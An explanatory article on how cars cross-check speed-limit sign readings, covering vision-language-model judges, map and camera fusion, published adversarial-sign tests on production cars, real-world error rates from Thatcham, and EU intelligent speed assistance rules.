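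Generating text takes up most of the response time. Many of these models produce a long chain of reasoning before answering, which the user may never see. Qwen3.5-4B produced about 4,800 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 700. Jev 1.14 outputs a probability for each possible answer without generating any text, so it is fast enough to check almost every new path of a driving model that plans ten times a second. But it raised false alarms on 22 of 74 matching paths, more than any other judge with the same data.

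Leaving out the reasoning lowered the single-stage version's accuracy on the 235 generated clips from 74.5% to 62.1%. Compressing a model may not make it faster. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues stored LLaVA-7B's parameters with less precision, it slowed to 2.2 seconds with 8-bit numbers and 11.7 seconds with 4-bit numbers. All the times in the table come from data-centre hardware or online services, and a car's own computer would probably be slower.

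A check on a higher speed limit can take longer than a check on braking, because the car can keep to the old limit while it waits. Suppose a car at 35 mph reads a genuine 55 mph sign. Waiting 3.75 seconds for the check before accelerating adds less than 1.4 seconds to the trip, and even waiting 46.9 seconds adds at most 17. A false low limit leaves less time, because the car has to decide before it passes the sign whether to brake.

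### Using language only during training

Carmakers can avoid the delay altogether by using the vision-language model only to train a better sign reader. This is the idea behind LAMDA, the method in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*. NVILA first describes each type of sign in a sentence, such as "White sign, red border, number 50". A separate network turns these descriptions, and the names of the signs, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The sign reader then learns with three goals:

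$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{description}} + \mu L_{\text{name}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for a wrong label. The second pulls the reader's internal features towards the description of the correct sign. The third trains it to recognize which signs have similar names, so that it treats some mistakes as closer than others. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ worked best at 1. After training, engineers remove the language parts, and the reader is as fast as an ordinary one.

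The gains varied a lot. On German signs with adversarial shadows, one small network's accuracy rose from 61% to 74%, while a more modern network's rose from 71% to 74%. With irrelevant text in place of the descriptions, the small network's accuracy fell by 6 points instead of rising by 13, so the content of the descriptions seems to matter.

In photographs of a real 35 mph sign, the method raised the number of correct readings from 6 to 12 out of 16, a gain of 37.5 percentage points, but all 16 readings were of the same altered sign. In much larger tests on edited images, it gained only 2 to 8 points against the same type of attack, a printed patch. These smaller gains are probably a better guide to how much the method would help on other signs.

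The published accuracies also combine speed limits with other signs. The third training goal might even make speed limits easier to confuse with one another, because "speed limit 30" and "speed limit 80" have almost the same name. The attackers designed their patterns on other networks, and the researchers leave attacks on the finished sign reader to future work.

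## How cars on the road cross-check speed limits

Even a sign reader that copes well with altered signs still depends on the sign. Some cars also look up the speed limit in a digital map. Carmakers publish little about how they combine the map and the sign reader, so most of the evidence comes from research prototypes, a patent, one supplier's own description, and tests by outsiders who could see only the car's final output.

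### Combining a camera with a map

In 2008, engineers at Siemens and the car supplier VDO published an early method. Bahlmann, Pellkofer and colleagues, in *Multi-modal Speed Limit Assistants*, treated the camera and the map as two pieces of evidence about the same sign. The camera's classifier gives each possible sign $l$ a score $p(x \mid l)$ for how well it fits the picture $x$. The map entry $m$, which consists of the type of road and the stored limit, gives each sign a probability $P(l \mid m)$. By Bayes' theorem,

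$$P(l \mid x, m) \propto p(x \mid l)\, P(l \mid m)$$

and the car adopts the sign with the highest product.

Measuring the map probabilities would have required 2,784 estimates, one for each combination of 29 signs, six road types and 16 stored limits. The engineers didn't have enough data, so they wrote rules based on German traffic law. A sign that matches the map gets a weight of 1, other possible signs get 0.7, and impossible signs get 0. These include limits above 60 km/h on an urban road, limits below 60 km/h on a motorway, and any limit higher than the one in the map. The last rule assumes that the true limit differs from the stored one only at roadworks, where it is lower.

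Their example is an 80 km/h sign on a motorway with the digits printed off-centre, which confused the camera.

| Sign | Camera score | Map weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |

The car would have chosen 60 from the camera alone, but with the map it correctly chooses 80. A check against the surrounding scene could at best have rejected the 60.

The rule against exceeding the map's limit also stops small increases, which a scene check tends to miss. If the map gives 50 km/h for an urban road, the car assigns a sign altered to read 60 a weight of 0, regardless of the camera's confidence. But the car also rejects genuine signs where authorities have raised the limit since the last map update.

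The car accepts false low limits more readily. Suppose the map gives 120 km/h for a motorway, and an altered sign gets a camera score of 0.90 for 60 and 0.05 for 120. Multiplying these scores by the weights gives 0.63 and 0.05, so the car adopts 60. Any system that accepts genuine roadworks signs has this weakness, because a real 60 sign would produce the same scores. But a false 5 km/h sign on a motorway, like those that Ma and colleagues showed to production cars, would get a weight of 0.

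Bahlmann and colleagues report only this example. They call their choice of weights rather ad hoc and leave measuring error rates to later work.

### When the camera and the map are both wrong

Multiplying the two scores doesn't help if both sources support the same wrong limit. Bargeton, Moutarde and colleagues (2010), in *Joint Interpretation of On-Board Vision and Static GPS Cartography*, found such a case while testing a prototype at Mines ParisTech, a French engineering school. The car had taken an exit with a 50 km/h limit. The camera read an 80 km/h sign to the left, which applied to the main road. The map also gave 80, because the system had placed the car on the wrong road, so no weighting of the two answers could produce 50.

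The prototype therefore had a third source, a program that detects lane changes from the camera image. When the camera reads a limit with an arrow for the exit lane, the system ignores that limit unless the car moves into the lane. Once the car is there, the system accepts only lower limits, so it ignored the 80. The system uses the map's limit only when the last accepted sign is too old and no nearby road has a different limit.

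The exit rule checks a reading against the car's situation without estimating a speed. But on the main road, the prototype accepts any sign without an exit arrow, even if the map gives a different limit, so it would probably have accepted a taped sign like McAfee's. The camera correctly detected and read about 90% of the main speed signs and detected about 80% of the exit arrows. Bargeton and colleagues tested the whole system in several difficult situations but don't give an error rate for the limit it finally chose.

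### A patent on estimating the limit from the surroundings

*Perception-based speed limit estimation and learning* (Mullen, 2019), a patent assigned to Ford, comes closer to a scene check. It describes a system that estimates the legal limit from features such as the number and width of the lanes, houses, parked cars, kerbs and bends. When the car gets a limit from a trusted source, such as a sign, a map or a message from another vehicle, the system can use that limit as a label for the surroundings and update its estimates. After the car has driven on many narrow streets with houses and a 25 mph limit, the system would estimate 25 mph on a similar street without a sign.

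Mullen suggests that drivers or automated systems could use the estimate as a "sanity check". But in two of the patent's three main claims, the system estimates a limit only when it has no arbitrated one. If the camera read a taped sign as 85 mph, the car would have an arbitrated limit and wouldn't make an estimate. It might also learn 85 as the label for that kind of street. To work as a scene check, the system would have to make an estimate every time and compare it with the sign.

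A patent also doesn't show that the invention is in any car. Ford may have built the system, built something simpler, or done nothing with it.

### The case against relying on maps

NVIDIA, a chipmaker and driving-software developer, argues that the camera should be the main source for speed limits. According to NVIDIA's *Performing Live*, a map may be outdated or may assign a sign to the wrong lane. If the map or the car's estimate of its position is inaccurate, the car may register a new limit well after passing the sign. Some limits also depend on the time of day, as in school zones, or appear on electronic signs that change with conditions.

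Other signs, such as the German sign for the start of a motorway, imply a limit without showing a number. If the law behind such a sign changes, engineers have to correct every affected place on a map, while a camera-based system needs only one new rule.

NVIDIA's system uses one network to find signs, another to classify them and a third to work out the car's possible paths, so that it can match each sign to a lane. This should help against ordinary mistakes such as obeying a sign meant for an exit. It doesn't help against an altered number on a sign that does apply to the car's lane. NVIDIA also says that carmakers can combine the result with a map to make it more robust, so it objects only to depending on maps. NVIDIA's post gives no error rates for either approach.

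### Paper signs and a frozen sign reader

One production car did little to check the speed limits it read. For Portcullis Labs' *Is your sign signed?* (2017), a security team at Cisco printed speed limits on plain paper and held them up by hand as the car drove past. The car displayed limits of up to 130 mph, although the highest limit in Britain is 70. The team concluded that the car made no further check of whether a sign was "legitimate or even sensible". At the least, no check stopped it from displaying 130 mph. The team didn't test whether a speed limiter would have acted on a false sign.

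The camera may have read 130 because it used the same list of signs for several countries, since 130 is the highest number on the list of German signs that Bahlmann and colleagues used. Portcullis Labs suggests rejecting any reading above the national maximum and using satellite positioning to identify the country. This check would have rejected the 130 but would accept a false 70 on a street with a 30 mph limit.

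A test in which the car doesn't accept the false sign is harder to interpret. In 2019 drive-by tests by Morgulis and colleagues, the car responded to adversarial signs by showing the true limit, showing the attacker's limit, showing nothing, or freezing, which meant it stopped reading signs for about a minute. They counted a freeze as a successful attack, so the roughly 40% of printed signs that fooled the car apparently include some that only froze the system. They could record only the final output, so they don't know what caused the freeze.

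The researchers counted an attack as failed if the car did not react, because ignoring a suspicious sign is a reasonable defence. But the car may simply have failed to detect the sign. A driver who relies on the display would then still see the old limit.

### How a car's memory affects attacks

Wang and colleagues tested four production car models from 2023 and 2024, more than any of these other studies. They tried 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. None of the 18 that involved speed limit signs worked, and the only two that did work hid a stop sign from the same car. Each combination was run only three times, and three failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%, so each individual result is weak evidence.

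The cars also drove at only 5 mph, the limit on the rooftop car park where the tests took place. At that speed, a car takes 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with 2.2 seconds at 30 mph on a street. The extra time to read each sign makes it harder to hide the sign from the car.

Because most of these cars store the signs they read, hiding a sign is harder than making one appear. To see how much harder, suppose the car has $m$ separate chances to detect and store a sign, and the attack works on each one with probability $x$. The probabilities of hiding a real sign and of making a false one appear are then

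$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and five chances, an attacker hides a sign 3% of the time and makes a false one appear 97% of the time.

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas to printed attacks they had photographed outdoors. One hiding attack worked on 57% of frames, but its calculated success rate over the whole approach was only 7%. Another published method had calculated success rates of 12% for hiding a sign and 64% for making one appear, when the attacker designed the patterns on a different network.

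The formulas treat each chance as independent, so they probably overstate how hard hiding is. A pattern that fools a network at one moment is likely to fool it a moment later. In the tests with real cars, every combination either worked in all three runs or failed in all three.

The effect of an altered number depends on which reading the car keeps. Wang and colleagues explain that the attack has to work from far away if the first reading stays in memory, or just before the car reaches the sign if later readings replace earlier ones. They didn't test which reading the cars keep.

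All three cars that read speed limits displayed a new limit only as they passed the sign. This leaves time for a scene check. If a car at 30 mph first reads a sign from 30 metres away, the checker has about two seconds before the limit applies. It makes sense to check the stored reading at the end of that time rather than check every frame, because an attacker could get past a frame-by-frame check if it failed on just one frame.

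### How often cars show the wrong limit without an attack

In June 2026, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research published results from test drives of three cars with intelligent speed assistance (also called intelligent speed adaptation). Thatcham measured accuracy at each change of limit as well as over the distance driven (Awan, 2026, *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*).

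Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* gives the figures for the worst and best cars. In these figures, delays of up to two seconds don't count as errors.

| Car | Correct limit, by distance | Correct limit, by change of limit |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The MG was wrong at about one in four speed limit changes, but for less than 9% of the distance. If each error lasted until the next change, the stretches where the car had the wrong limit were on average just over a quarter as long as those where it was right. The car may also have corrected some errors before the next change. Neither Autocar nor Awan describes the route or gives the number of limit changes, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other roads.

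Hyde (2026), in *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, gives a failure rate of 25% in the headline. This is the worst car's result and counts every wrong limit displayed. Some of these errors may have come from missed signs or an outdated map instead of a misread number.

At these error rates, a scene check looks much more useful than it did in the earlier estimate, where only about one alarm in 100 was useful. If the check still catches half of all errors and has a false alarm rate of 5%, 78% of its alarms would be useful in the MG and 52% in the BMW. A real check may well catch fewer of these errors, because many wrong limits are probably close to the right one. But even if it caught only one in ten, 41% of its alarms would be useful in the MG and 18% in the BMW.

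Some of the errors can be caught without checking the scene. All three cars repeatedly displayed limits that aren't legal in the UK: 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. A Thatcham engineer quoted by Awan recommends filtering out limits that a country doesn't use, much as Portcullis had suggested nine years earlier. Some of the low readings may have been accurate, because some private land in Britain has 5 or 10 mph signs, but a 100 mph limit isn't correct anywhere in Britain.

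A map doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Auto Express' *BMW tops assisted-driving rankings in latest Thatcham and EuroNCAP assessment* (2021) reports that a British assessment gave the Vauxhall Mokka-e its lowest grade because the car's speed assistance used only a camera. But Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, says that the hybrid version of the MG ZS combines a map with a camera. If the MG ZS that Thatcham tested had the same system, the worst of the three cars used both a map and a camera.

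### What EU rules require

Intelligent speed assistance has been compulsory in new cars in the EU since July 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) requires the system to recognise signs that show a numerical limit and determine the limit no later than two seconds after the car passes the sign. The system can use a camera or "other effective methods", so this requirement doesn't oblige a carmaker to use two sources.

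The regulation also requires carmakers to avoid or minimise errors under real driving conditions. Autocar reports that a car passes the approval test if it shows the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance on a 250-mile drive. The MG would pass by that measure, even though it got about one in four changes of limit wrong.

The driver can switch the system off, fully or partly, but it comes back on each time the car starts. According to Autocar, the driver can also override the system if it controls the speed instead of only giving warnings. The regulation requires carmakers to report how much drivers switch the system off and how often they override the limit. Thatcham fears that wrong limits will lead drivers to switch it off, but the reports could show only how often they do so, not whether errors are the reason.

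When the system can't determine a limit, it has to notify the driver. It may then display an assumed limit with a question mark beside it. A carmaker could use a similar display for a limit that fails a scene check, so the driver knows to look for the next sign.

The requirement to recognise signs offers little protection against attacks. It applies to signs that have a standard design and position and no significant damage, such as vandalism, so a car can meet it even if it can't cope with signs that someone has visibly altered. The regulation also requires protection against "simple unauthorised modification", but this means tampering with the system in the car, not with a road sign.

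Other organisations are developing their own tests. *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers testing the display and the warnings on a closed track. Track tests make it easy to compare cars under the same conditions, but they can't measure how often a car is wrong on ordinary roads. Autocar reports that Euro NCAP plans to drive each car about 1,200 miles in at least three European countries, which should give a much better estimate of that error rate.

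### Finding out which check a car uses

These tests don't show which checks a car performs internally. The three cars that read speed limits in the study by Wang and colleagues all accepted a genuine 25 mph sign on the roof of a car park, where no map would have listed it. These cars evidently don't need a map to confirm a sign where the map has no limit, but they might still compare signs with the map on ordinary roads. The researchers found no mention of a second source in manuals or on websites for 12 of the 13 brands that document sign reading, but a carmaker may use one without advertising it. The test also can't show whether the cars check signs against the surrounding scene, because 25 mph isn't an absurd limit for a car park.

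A better test would use genuine, undamaged signs on closed roads, so that an altered pattern couldn't be the reason for a refusal. In Britain, for example, testers could put up a 70 mph sign, which would pass a filter for legal limits, in three places:

| Street with houses, 30 mph in the map | Similar private road, no limit in the map | Wide private road, no limit in the map | Most likely explanation |
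|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 70 | Accepts 70 | Accepts 70 | No effective check |
| Rejects 70 | Accepts 70 | Accepts 70 | Comparison with the map |
| Rejects 70 | Rejects 70 | Accepts 70 | Comparison with the surroundings |
| Rejects 70 | Rejects 70 | Rejects 70 | The car can't read the sign, or needs a map to confirm it |

The testers would have to approach each sign at the same speed and with the same previous limit in the car's memory, since either could affect the result. They should also repeat the test with a 30 mph sign in each place to confirm that the car can read signs there.
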